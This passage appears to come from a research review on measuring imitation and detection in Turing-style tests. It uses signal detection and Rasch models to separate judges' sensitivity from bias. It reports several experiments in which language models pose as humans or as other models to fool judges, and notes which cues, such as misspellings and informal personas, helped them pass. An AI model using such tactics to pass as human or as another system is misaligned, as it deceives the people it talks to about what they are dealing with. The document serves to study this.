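A live interrogator has to think of good questions and interpret the answers. When someone else judges the finished transcript, the questions stay the same and only the interpretation changes, so comparing the two judges can show whether detection fails because of poor questions or poor interpretation.

In the 2024 study, Rathi and colleagues sampled 500 transcripts and gave them to 109 students, each of whom read 50. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the interrogators who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. The interrogators may have done better because they asked the questions themselves, but they were recruited from social media and the students from a psychology department, so the two groups may also have differed in skill or motivation.

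*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the comparison, drawing live interrogators and readers from the same student population at the same time. The interrogators held 616 live conversations, and 50 other students each read 50 of these, chosen at random. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit in the earlier study probably came from differences between the two groups of judges.

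The readers' results also show how much the imitator's instructions matter. They caught GPT-4o in 70% of its transcripts when its prompt told it little more than to persuade the interrogator that it was human, in 36% when it played a sarcastic character, and in 16% when it wrote informally with spelling mistakes. They caught ELIZA in 88%. They accepted real people as human 73% of the time, less often than they accepted the informal version of GPT-4o.

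Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference between reading and questioning. People who read conversations on set topics such as sport and films correctly labelled 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the AI ones, an average of about 57%. In a separate live test, judges who could ask any question identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time.

These results are easier to reconcile if detection depends on someone asking probing questions. The readers in *Judging the Judges* saw conversations in which an interrogator had been trying to expose the witness. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues used for reading, nobody had been told to work out what the other party was. Their live test also differed from their reading test in other ways. Live judges compared a person and a program side by side, and the program's response times could have given it away. GPT-3.5 also sometimes answered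 unsafe questions by stating that it was an AI. When the researchers switched to a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, live judges no longer got everything right, so part of their earlier perfect score came from GPT-3.5's safety training rather than their own skill.

Language models have had mixed results when judging transcripts. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o did significantly worse than both groups of people. The best recent models do better than people on the same material. Hager and colleagues used 557 pairs of transcripts, on which the original interrogators had been right 54.6% of the time. Opus 4.6 scored 77.9%, GPT-5.5 75.9% and GPT-5.4 68.2%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 50%. The comparison leaves out games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words. *HAL* (2026), which uses the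 same 557 games, says these were dropped because they were "either obvious or uninformative".

So the transcripts contained much evidence that the interrogators had missed. It is less clear how much of the models' advantage is general skill. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have seen text from them in training. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Opus scored almost the same with no reasoning as with the maximum, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4%.

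The test format can affect a judge's apparent skill more than switching models does. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts, but not which were right. GPTZero was right about 77.4% of single conversations and 89.4% of pairs. Signal detection theory roughly predicts this gap, since 89.4% accuracy on forced choices between pairs corresponds to at most 81% on single conversations. An experimenter should therefore calibrate a distinguisher in the exact format that the imitation test will use.

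Bias remains a problem whenever a model judges one text at a time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine models as judges of recorded speech and found that they averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several, including GPT-4o's audio version, called most dialogues human, while SeaLLMs-Audio leaned strongly towards "machine". A judge biased towards "machine" would correctly label ELIZA regardless of what ELIZA wrote. A bias towards "human" could explain a result Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, where seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

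### Turn limits and instructions in the GTT

Even a single distinguisher's skill can vary with the number of turns it has. Mitropolsky and colleagues took five pairs of models from the GTT and required the distinguisher to use a set number of turns, from one to eight, before giving its verdict. Opus's success at catching Gemini rose from 40% to 90%, and Gemini's success at catching Opus rose from 20% with one turn to between 70% and 80% with three to five. Ministral accepted nearly all of Gemini's imitations however many turns it had.

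Extra turns help only a distinguisher that can use them. They may also have made Opus stricter in general. Matching conversations with real copies at each turn limit would show whether they did. Opus caught Gemini in only 22 of 40 conversations in the main experiment, even though the limit there was 40 questions. It could stop once it was confident, and it may have stopped too early. The turn-limit experiment had smaller samples, so part of the difference between the two experiments could be chance.

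Studies of finished transcripts found no such benefit from length. Hager and colleagues saw no simple relation between length and accuracy, and the students who read transcripts in the 2024 study did worse on longer ones. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the short transcripts may have contained the most revealing answers, because interrogators could end a conversation once they were confident. If so, length partly reflects how hard the witness was to judge. Mitropolsky and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the number of turns in advance.

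Instructions affected Opus even more. This table shows how many imitations it caught under the original instructions, when told to ignore style and identity, and when also told to ask the hardest questions it could check. The figures in brackets are d′.

| Imitator | Original instructions | No style or identity | Hard questions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 (3.86) | 24 of 25 (3.64) | 24 of 25 (3.64) |
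| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 (3.37) | 7 of 25 (1.51) | 15 of 25 (2.31) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 (1.91) | 1 of 25 (0.50) | 5 of 25 (1.27) |

Opus accepted 39 of 40 real copies under the original instructions and all 25 under each of the other sets of instructions. The ban on style and identity barely affected its ability to detect Ministral, but reduced its success against Qwen by more than two thirds and almost eliminated its success against Gemini. An experimenter who tested Opus only against Ministral would have missed this loss and concluded that the new instructions did no harm.

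The results also suggest that Opus had been relying on its original questions about style and identity, which were evidently good at exposing Gemini. When the researchers changed only the wording and order of the instructions, Opus caught Gemini in 11 of 20 conversations, the same share as before.

Changing the instructions had a less clear effect on other distinguishers. Gemini's detections of Opus fell from 23 of 40 to 9 of 25 under the ban, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 43 percentage points to a gain of 3. Qwen caught 1 of Ministral's 25 imitations under the original instructions, none under the ban and 5 when told to ask hard questions. Each model therefore needs a new calibration curve whenever its instructions or the number of turns changes.

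### Recognising one's own text

In the GTT, the distinguisher tries to recognise other copies of itself. Opus, Gemini, Qwen and Ministral all accepted at least 92% of their own copies under the original instructions, but only Opus and Gemini also rejected most of the imitations.

The other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is also mixed. Most of the models that St. Amand and colleagues tested could still recognise their own text after an adjustment for quality, but much of the apparent skill in such tests came from a preference for good answers or from differences in length. Models can evidently recognise their own text in some tests, but they often rely on cues that an imitator could copy or an experimenter could remove.

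A model can fail to recognize its own text as machine-written when the text is disguised. GPT-4 usually took the best GPT-4 witness for a person, as described above. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted a version of GPT-4o that wrote informally and misspelled words as human more often than it accepted real people. Each judge only had to decide whether a machine had written the text, not which model, and being the same model as the witness didn't help.

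### Are good imitators good distinguishers?

A model that imitates others well might plausibly also be good at detecting imitations. The GTT allows a rough check because all nine models served as both imitator and judge. The middle column shows how often the other eight models accepted each model's imitations of them, and the last column shows its accuracy as a judge.

| Model | Accepted as imitator | Accuracy as distinguisher |
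|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.52, which could arise by chance with only nine models. The weakest imitators were also poor distinguishers, but the five best imitators show no sign of a link between the two skills. GPT-5.4 was the most successful imitator and the least accurate distinguisher of the five. Excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.75, but dropping the model that least fits the pattern after seeing the data is bound to make the pattern look stronger.

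GPT-5.4's low accuracy partly reflects its tendency to reject its own copies. In the forced-choice test of Hager and colleagues, where that tendency can't matter, it scored between 64% and 68% depending on its reasoning effort, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 58% to 63%. Sonnet had been well ahead in the GTT. The forced-choice task is to recognise a person and the GTT task is to recognise a copy of oneself, but the reversal fits the idea that GPT-5.4 can detect more than its GTT verdicts suggest. Opus beat both models in both tests.

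The three-party Turing test suggests another way that a model's skill at imitation can differ from its skill at detection. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds with a persona written by people and 36% without one. Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". Working out which habits would give a program away is close to what a good interrogator does, and GPT-4.5 needed people to do much of that work.

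## Crossing imitators with distinguishers to score each

The GTT's scores for imitation and detection depend on each other. Only Opus judged imitations of Opus, and only GPT-5.4 judged imitations of GPT-5.4, so a model's score in either role depends on which models played the other role. A crossed design reduces this dependence by having several models judge the same pairs of imitator and target. The experimenter can then see whether one imitator escapes detection by every judge, or one judge misses every imitator.

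### A number for each skill

Suppose that imitator i poses as target t, and distinguisher j decides whether it is the real one. A simple model of the result is

z(acceptance rate) = b_j − s_j · g_it.

As before, z is the probit, which converts a rate into standard deviations. Distinguisher j has a bias towards acceptance, b_j, and a sensitivity, s_j. The gap between imitator i and target t is g_it, though g stood for the genuine-target acceptance rate in earlier formulas. A real copy of the target has a gap of zero, so its acceptance rate depends only on b_j. The product s_j · g_it is distinguisher j's d′ for that imitator and target.

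In this invented example, two distinguishers judge two imitators of the same target. Both distinguishers have a bias of 1, but the sharp one has a sensitivity of 1 and the dull one 0.5. The close imitator has a gap of 1 and the loose imitator a gap of 2.

| | Real copies accepted | Close imitator accepted | Loose imitator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp distinguisher** | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| **Dull distinguisher** | 84% | 69% | 50% |

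The sharp distinguisher accepts the close imitator half the time, and the dull distinguisher accepts the loose imitator half the time. If an experimenter had run only those two pairs, the imitators would have looked equally good, even though the loose imitator's gap is twice the close imitator's. Both distinguishers accept the genuine target at the same rate, so the experimenter couldn't have spotted the mistake from those rates.

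The experimenter can use the six rates to compare the distinguishers' sensitivities and the imitators' gaps. Both distinguishers have a rate of 0.84 on real copies, so both biases are z(0.84), or 1. Subtracting z of each imitator's rate from this bias gives d′. For the sharp distinguisher, d′ is 1 with the close imitator and 2 with the loose one. For the dull distinguisher, the values are 0.5 and 1. The sharp distinguisher is therefore twice as sensitive, since its d′ is double the dull one's for both imitators. The loose imitator's d′ is twice the close one's with both distinguishers, so its gap is twice as large.

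### What can't be known when each target judges itself

Because each pair in the GTT has only one judge, the verdicts determine the product s · g but not s and g separately. If we doubled Opus's sensitivity and halved the gap of every model that imitated Opus, the predicted acceptance rates would not change.

Gemini's d′ was 1.91 when it imitated Opus and 0.63 when it imitated GPT-5.4. Its imitation of GPT-5.4 was three times as close if Opus and GPT-5.4 are equally sensitive judges, but the two imitations were equally close if Opus is three times as sensitive. More conversations of the same kind could not show which is right, because the nine models form 72 pairs of imitator and target, and these give only 72 products of gap and sensitivity from which to estimate 72 gaps and 9 sensitivities. The data can still rank the imitators of any one target, since they all face the same judge.

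Yuan and colleagues found that some targets are harder to imitate than others, so it is doubtful that an imitator has the same gap for every target. If it did, the GTT would already be a crossed design.

The other way is to have distinguishers judge the same pairs. If Opus and GPT-5.4 both judged Gemini's imitation of Qwen, and d′ was 1.5 for Opus and 0.5 for GPT-5.4, we would know that Opus is three times as sensitive for that pair. If four distinguishers judge the same 12 pairs, they produce 48 values of d′. The experimenter has to estimate only 4 sensitivities and 12 gaps, so the extra values can be used to check whether the model fits. The distinguishers don't all have to judge every pair, as long as shared pairs connect them, directly or through other distinguishers.

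Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. Their judges compare the quality of two models' answers, and each verdict depends on the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the difference in quality. They show that these verdicts determine the sensitivities only up to a common scale, and only if at least two of the models differ in quality. Similarly, in an imitation test, every distinguisher has a d′ of zero against a perfect imitator, so those results can't be used to estimate any distinguisher's sensitivity.

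The experimenter has to choose the scale, for example by setting one reference distinguisher's sensitivity to 1. An open model with a fixed version and fixed instructions would suit this role because other researchers could reuse it.

Comparing sensitivities takes a lot of data. The true ratio of the two sensitivities in the example is 2, but with 40 conversations for each rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 4 using the loose imitator alone, and from about 0.5 to 8 using the close imitator alone. Pairs with a clear gap are therefore the most useful for comparing distinguishers, as long as the gap isn't so large that every distinguisher rejects every imitation. Measuring the close imitator's gap to a given precision takes about four times as many conversations with the dull distinguisher as with the sharp one.

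A crossed design can also help explain a negative d′, such as the −0.87 for GPT-4.5 with a persona in the three-party Turing test. Either the imitator seems more like the target than the target does, so its gap is negative, or the distinguisher associates a real difference with the wrong source, so its sensitivity is negative. If several distinguishers have a negative d′ for the same imitator and a positive d′ for the others, the imitator is the more likely cause. If one distinguisher has a negative d′ for most imitators, the cause is more likely the distinguisher. This reasoning assumes that most distinguishers associate differences with the correct source, because reversing the sign of every gap and sensitivity would leave the predictions unchanged.

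### The GTT's Fooling and Distinguishing Scores

Mitropolsky and colleagues give each model three scores. The Fooling Score is the model's average acceptance rate as an imitator, the Distinguishing Score is its average accuracy as a judge, and the Turing Score is the average of the two. The Turing Score equals the model's chance of success if we pick an opponent at random and then toss a coin to decide which role the model plays.

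A model that always answers "no" accepts none of its real copies and rejects all of the imitations, so its Distinguishing Score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. A model that always answers "yes" also scores 0.5. Mistral Large scored 0.448, so it would have done better by giving the same answer every time. GPT-5.4 scored 0.55, which is only slightly better than 0.5.

Each judge contributes one eighth of every other model's Fooling Score. If a judge switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no", the other eight models' scores each fall by 12.5 percentage points, while its own stays the same. A model that can't distinguish imitations from real copies would therefore rank higher by always answering "no" than by always answering "yes".

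GPT-5.4 has the highest Fooling Score and is also the strictest judge, so its rejections lowered every score except its own. It scored 0.907 and Opus scored 0.721. But Opus's score includes judgments by GPT-5.4, which accepted Opus 1 time in 40, while GPT-5.4's score includes judgments by Opus, which accepted GPT-5.4 all 40 times.

We can make the comparison fairer by leaving out those two results. The other seven models judged both imitators, and each imitator had the same seven targets. The averages become

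GPT-5.4: (8 × 0.907 − 1.000) / 7 = 0.89

Opus: (8 × 0.721 − 0.025) / 7 = 0.82.

GPT-5.4's lead over Opus shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07, and about half of the remaining lead comes from one judge, Gemini, which accepted 28 of 40 imitations by GPT-5.4 and 17 of 40 by Opus. The standard error of the difference could be as large as 0.04, so GPT-5.4 may be only slightly better than Opus at imitating these seven models, if it is better at all. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini also shrinks, from 0.18 to 0.11.

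The Distinguishing Score has the reverse problem, because GPT-5.4 never had to detect its own imitations, which were the hardest for the other judges to detect.

### A pilot with outside distinguishers

Mitropolsky and colleagues also ran a small crossed experiment. They used four distinguishers, Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B, and added GPT-5.4 as a fifth imitator and target. The distinguisher decided whether its partner was a named model, such as Qwen, or another copy of itself. This table shows how often each distinguisher accepted each imitator, averaged over three targets. The averages exclude cases where the distinguisher was also the imitator or the target.

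| Imitator | Opus as judge | DeepSeek as judge | Qwen as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 87% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 93% | 84% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 96% | 64% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | – | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 83% | – | 0% |

Acceptance rates depended far more on the judge than on the imitator. DeepSeek accepted 83% to 96% of each model's imitations, while Gemini accepted 0% to 3%. The largest difference between imitators with the same judge was 42 percentage points, when Opus was judging.

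Gemini was the most accurate distinguisher in the main experiment, where it accepted 38 of 40 copies of itself. In the pilot, the researchers noted that it seemed especially inclined to answer "imitation", even when the partner was the real target. Its bias evidently changed with the question. An experiment with outside distinguishers therefore needs a separate value of b, and separate conversations with real copies, for each combination of distinguisher and target.

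The pilot included such conversations, but its scores don't use them. One score is the acceptance rate in the table. The other, called resistance, measures how often a distinguisher rejects other models' imitations of a given target. Opus rejected 88% of imitations of GPT-5.4, 80% of those of Gemini, 34% of those of Qwen and 25% of those of DeepSeek. Qwen and DeepSeek may be easy to imitate, but Opus may also know little about how they write and accept almost any model presented as them. If so, it couldn't reliably tell real copies from imitations. Averaging the two scores can't correct for bias, because a distinguisher that rejects everything gives every model an acceptance rate of 0, a resistance of 1 and an average of 0.5. Gemini's averages all lay between 0.48 and 0.52.

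The number of conversations is small and unclear. The researchers report 10 for each pair, so each percentage in the table should represent about 30 conversations. But the exact figure for GPT-5.4 under Opus, 0.656, can't be the average of three rates based on 10 conversations each, so at least one pair had a different number. They also mention a total of 80 tests, which may be the number of combinations of four distinguishers and 20 ordered pairs of different models. It can't be the number of conversations if each pair had 10.

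The ranking of the imitators is uncertain because the samples are so small. Opus was the most successful imitator with DeepSeek as judge and the least successful with Qwen as judge. This reversal could come from a real difference in what the two judges detect, from chance, or from the slightly different sets of targets.

### Rating systems from games

Researchers faced a similar problem with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce fake data, usually images, while a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran tournaments between many generators and many discriminators. They scored the generators by average win rate and by Glicko2, a rating system for players of games such as chess. Glicko2 estimates every player's skill from all the results, so a win against a strong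 discriminator raises a generator's rating more than a win against a weak one.

In one tournament, the researchers used 20 saved versions each of a generator and its discriminator from a single training run. When every generator faced every discriminator, both the win rate and the skill rating tracked the generator's improvement. When the researchers left out matches between versions from very different stages of training, the win rate became uninformative because early generators faced only early discriminators, but the skill rating still tracked the improvement. A skill rating could reduce the GTT's problem with unequal sets of judges in the same way.

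The discriminators in these tournaments judged real images as well as fakes, and every mistake counted as a win for the generator, including calling a real image fake. Olsson and colleagues did this so that a discriminator couldn't earn the highest rating by calling everything fake. Under this rule, Opus would have a win rate of 42% against GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 would have 51% against Opus. The corresponding acceptance rates in the Fooling Score are 2.5% and 100%.

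A single rating for each discriminator can't show whether it loses because of low sensitivity or strong bias. Olsson and colleagues also point out that ratings are valid only within one tournament, and that a generator with little variety can do well when discriminators judge one image at a time. *Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) later used Glicko2 ratings to select both generators and discriminators for further training, with each new network inheriting its parent's rating.

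### Rasch models from educational testing

Some examiners mark essays more severely than others, and a student shouldn't get a lower grade for having a severe one. Many-facet Rasch models correct for this by estimating the quality of the work, the difficulty of each question and the severity of each examiner on a common scale. In an imitation test, severity corresponds to a negative b.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied these models to nine language models in *Rating the Raters*. The models, which included Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. The formula was

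log odds of the higher of two adjacent ratings = θ − δ − α − τ,

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold between the two ratings. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning that they more readily described a comment as hateful. Severity also depended on how the researchers presented the task. When they reversed the order of the questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the higher of two ratings fell by almost half.

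Their method offers a way to compare results from different studies. They placed the language models on the human scale by keeping the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimating only the models' severities and thresholds. An experimenter could similarly measure the gaps of a fixed set of imitations with one panel of distinguishers, then estimate only the bias and sensitivity of each new distinguisher. Without such a link, each group of raters has its own scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, fits separate Rasch models to human and language-model raters of summaries, so a score of 1 may not mean the same thing in both.

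The ordinary Rasch model has no term for sensitivity, so it assumes that the difference between two imitators is equally clear to every distinguisher. The invented example breaks that assumption, because the acceptance rates for the close and loose imitators are one standard deviation apart with the sharp distinguisher and half a standard deviation apart with the dull one. Followers of the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, rather than adding terms to the formula to remove it.

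Other researchers do add a term. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) discusses a generalised version in which each rater has a severity parameter and a discrimination parameter, the second of which plays the role of s. Two equally severe raters can then differ in how much their ratings reveal, as the sharp and dull distinguishers do. This version limits discrimination to at most 1, because otherwise the estimates could become unstable and imply that one rater contributes 100 times as much information as another.

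The closest published relative of the model used here is in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which studies language models that choose between two answers. It describes each judge's preference as

log odds = a_j · q_i + b_j + random variation,

where q_i is the strength of the preference that the judges share, a_j is how strongly a judge responds to it, and b_j is the judge's leaning towards one answer. The estimates use the judges' probabilities, which carry more information than yes/no verdicts. But q_i is only what the judges have in common, and they might all share the same mistake. An imitation test has an advantage here because the experimenter knows which partner was the real target. The panel can still underestimate a gap if none of its members notices the difference, which is a good reason to include a trained classifier among the distinguishers.

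More data can make results less reliable if a model ignores differences in judges' sensitivity. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a model that treated all judges as equally sensitive gave biased scores. As the number of comparisons grew, its 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong values and contained the true score less often. The intervals from a model with a separate sensitivity for each judge contained the true score about 95% of the time.

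### Liars and lie detectors

Studies of lie detection also have two skills to separate, lying and spotting lies. Researchers in this field distinguish four quantities:

- Judge ability is how well a person tells lies from truths, and corresponds to s.
- Judge credulity is how readily a person believes others, and corresponds to b.
- Sender detectability is how easily others can tell a person's lies from the same person's truths, and corresponds to the gap.
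- Sender credibility is how often others believe a person, whether or not it is the truth. It has no exact counterpart in an imitation test, where the imitator and the target are different models.

In a 2008 meta-analysis, summarised in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Bond and DePaulo estimated how much people vary in each of these. They combined 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders, and separated real differences between people from measurement error. They found almost no evidence that judges differ in ability. The reliability of a judge's score was 0.13 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, so a person who did well on some statements was hardly more likely to do well on others. *Deceptively simple* concludes that whether a lie succeeds may depend more on the liar's skill than on the judge's. It criticises most experiments for treating all lies as equally good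 and rarely measuring how well each liar lies.

This finding doesn't carry over to language models as judges. The GTT's Distinguishing Scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.810, and most of the variation in the pilot came from the judges. But much of that variation was probably in credulity rather than ability, and human judges also differ more in credulity than in ability.

In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, people took turns sending true or false messages and judging those of others, so each person received a separate d′ for each role. The average d′ was below 0.1 in both roles, close to chance, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The correlation between the two d′ values was −0.47. A good liar has a low d′ as a sender, so the negative correlation means that people who were better at spotting lies also tended to be harder to catch. The link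 is about as strong as the one between Fooling and Distinguishing Scores in the GTT. Even among people, a test of detection is a poor substitute for a test of lying, because one skill accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other.

### Interactions between particular participants

Under the model b_j − s_j · g_it, all distinguishers with positive sensitivities rank imitations in the same order. Some data contradict this. In the study by Hager and colleagues, Opus always caught ELIZA but often missed modern models with a persona, while GPTZero often missed ELIZA and usually caught the modern models. The two distinguishers therefore rank ELIZA and the modern models in opposite orders as imitators of a person. Bias can't explain the reversal, because the judges made forced choices. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect depends on the particular combination of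 imitator and distinguisher.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with an invented example in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*. Three judges compare three answers to a programming question: one correct but terse, one polished but with a fatal bug, and one incomplete. The expert programmer prefers the terse answer, and the two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one. All three judges are equally sensitive to the quality they agree on, so adjusting for sensitivity changes nothing. When the researchers pool the verdicts, the terse answer beats the polished one only 31% of the time. Collecting more verdicts would only increase confidence in the ranking that the expert rejects.

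Their solution is to add a second component, which in the notation used here would give

z(acceptance rate) = b_j − s_j · g_it − u_j · v_it.

The gap g_it covers the response that the distinguishers on the panel share. The term v_it describes another way in which the imitation differs from the target, such as errors in mathematics, and u_j measures how much more or less than average distinguisher j responds to this difference. Several such components may be necessary.

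Interactions between models and questions can be common. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each model's severity to vary between questions, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant, compared with about 9 expected by chance even at their most lenient threshold. All nine models were less severe than expected on the question that asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, and generally more severe on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A single overall severity score for each model would not have shown this pattern.

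Without restrictions on the extra terms, the same pattern could count as either a shared gap or an interaction. Yu and colleagues require the second component to average zero across judges and to be unrelated to the shared ranking. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) similarly assumes that a rater's biases towards particular people average zero. The experimenter also needs repeated conversations for each combination, to tell an interaction from chance. In the invented example, suppose the dull distinguisher had accepted the close imitator 31% of the time instead of 69%. The close imitator would then have been easier for it to detect than the loose one, the opposite of the sharp distinguisher's result. With only 10 conversations for each rate, 3 acceptances instead of 5 could easily be chance, but with 200 conversations, 62 acceptances instead of 100 would be much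 less likely to be chance.

A model may be better at recognising imitations of itself than imitations of other models. The GTT can't show whether this is true, because each target judged only imitations of itself. An experimenter could test it by having Opus and Gemini each judge the same imitations of Opus and of Gemini, with real copies of both as controls. If each does relatively better with its own imitations, its sensitivity depends on the target, and it needs two scores, one for each target. If two distinguishers clearly disagree about which of two imitators is better, their results should also stay separate, because an average would depend on how many distinguishers of each kind were on the panel.

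## Reading a detection result

Once the imitator and the distinguisher have separate scores, we still have to decide what those scores support.

### What the common patterns support

If a distinguisher does little better than chance but a classifier sorts the same texts well, the imitation differs from the target and the distinguisher missed the difference, as people did when they judged GPT-5's short answers. The distinguisher's result then shows only that judges of its kind can barely tell the two apart, not that the imitation is close. It may still be useful, for instance to a company that cares only about its customers' judgment. The comparison is unfair if the classifier sees more text than the distinguisher, because a classifier that reads 50 replies at once can succeed where no judge could from one.

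If every tested distinguisher fails, including the classifier, a critic can still say that the tester didn't look hard enough or in the right way. Jones and Bergen point out that any claim to have passed a Turing test faces this objection, because passing amounts to proving that there is no difference. A calibration curve partly answers the objection by showing the smallest difference that each distinguisher would probably have caught. We can then conclude that any difference of the kinds the curve covers is smaller than that.

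Detection sometimes rests on one superficial cue, which researchers can check by changing the cue and rerunning the test. When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4 to make some spelling errors instead of few, the share of games in which people judged it human rose from 35% to 50%, though only 57 games used the version with few errors. An imitator that fails because of such a cue has still failed, but the next version may not, just as length no longer gave GPT-5 away.

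A cue can also point to the wrong source. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, apparently because the wording was predictable. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained some AI writing.

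Detection can succeed even when the imitator's answers match the target's in substance. Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers, but their classifier could still tell GPT-5's from people's. A detected imitator may therefore be as good as the target at the task, which is what matters to someone who wants to replace one model with another.

Equal scores aren't enough to show that the substance matches, though. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version on various benchmarks. In 145 of them the two had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. To show that an imitator matches the target's substance, the experimenter has to compare answers question by question.

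A detection result is hardest to interpret when the distinguisher rejects the genuine target. GPT-5.4 usually did, so its rejections are weak evidence about the imitators. A forced-choice test or confidence ratings can show whether such a judge is strict or can't recognise the target. Judges in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study were also wary of real people. Jones and Bergen suggest that participants may have assumed that few people were online, or may have strongly disliked being fooled. They also expect real people to have more trouble convincing judges as models improve. If so, even an unchanged imitator will more easily meet the standard of being accepted as often as a real person.

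### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the advantage is zero, and data from a small experiment rarely do. Suppose a distinguisher accepts 15 of 25 real copies and 10 of 25 imitations. The advantage is 0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.24. The result isn't significant, but it is compatible with an accuracy as high as 74%. If the true acceptance rates were 60% and 40%, about 70% of experiments this size would not show a significant difference.

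To support a claim of near-equality, the experimenter needs an equivalence margin, the largest advantage that would still count as passing. The test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. For a margin on both sides of zero, the usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST).

The sample size follows from the standard error of the advantage. With n conversations for each source, it is largest when both acceptance rates are 50%:

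SE = ½ √(¼/n + ¼/n) = √(1/(8n)).

For n = 25 this is 0.071, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or ±0.14. To narrow it to ±0.05, we need

n = 1.96² / (8 × 0.05²) ≈ 190.

Showing that the advantage is below 0.05 takes more. The estimate has to fall at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin, so that the upper 95% limit is below 0.05. If the true advantage is zero, the estimate will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero in 80% of experiments. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success, the margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors:

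n = 2.487² / (8 × 0.05²) ≈ 310.

The test needs 310 conversations with real copies and 310 with the imitator. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers. If the true advantage were 0.02 instead of zero, only 0.03 of the 0.05 margin would be left, and the test would need about 860 conversations per source.

These numbers are for showing that the advantage isn't too high. A strongly negative advantage also means that the distinguisher noticed a difference, since it then accepts the imitator more often than the target. Showing that the advantage lies between −0.05 and 0.05 takes about 430 conversations per source. (Singh plans two-sided tests with the same 0.842, which gives a power of about 60% instead of 80% when the true difference is zero.)

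The margin needs a justification, preferably written down before the experiment. For example, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent, using a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between these models and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also gave results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Such care seems to be rare. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

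Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin calculated from the data only shows which effects the data rule out. If that margin is wider than anyone would accept as negligible, the result is inconclusive.

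An equivalence test can't make up for a poor distinguisher, since a judge that always answers "target" would pass any imitator at any margin.

Opus can detect some imitations, but it accepted all 40 by GPT-5.4, along with 39 of 40 real copies. The 95% interval for its advantage, calculated with the method of Mitropolsky and colleagues, runs from −0.06 to 0.03. The upper end is below 0.05 despite the small sample because acceptance rates near 100% vary less than rates near 50%. With the reworded instructions, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18, so that result is inconclusive.

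### Dependent trials and many comparisons

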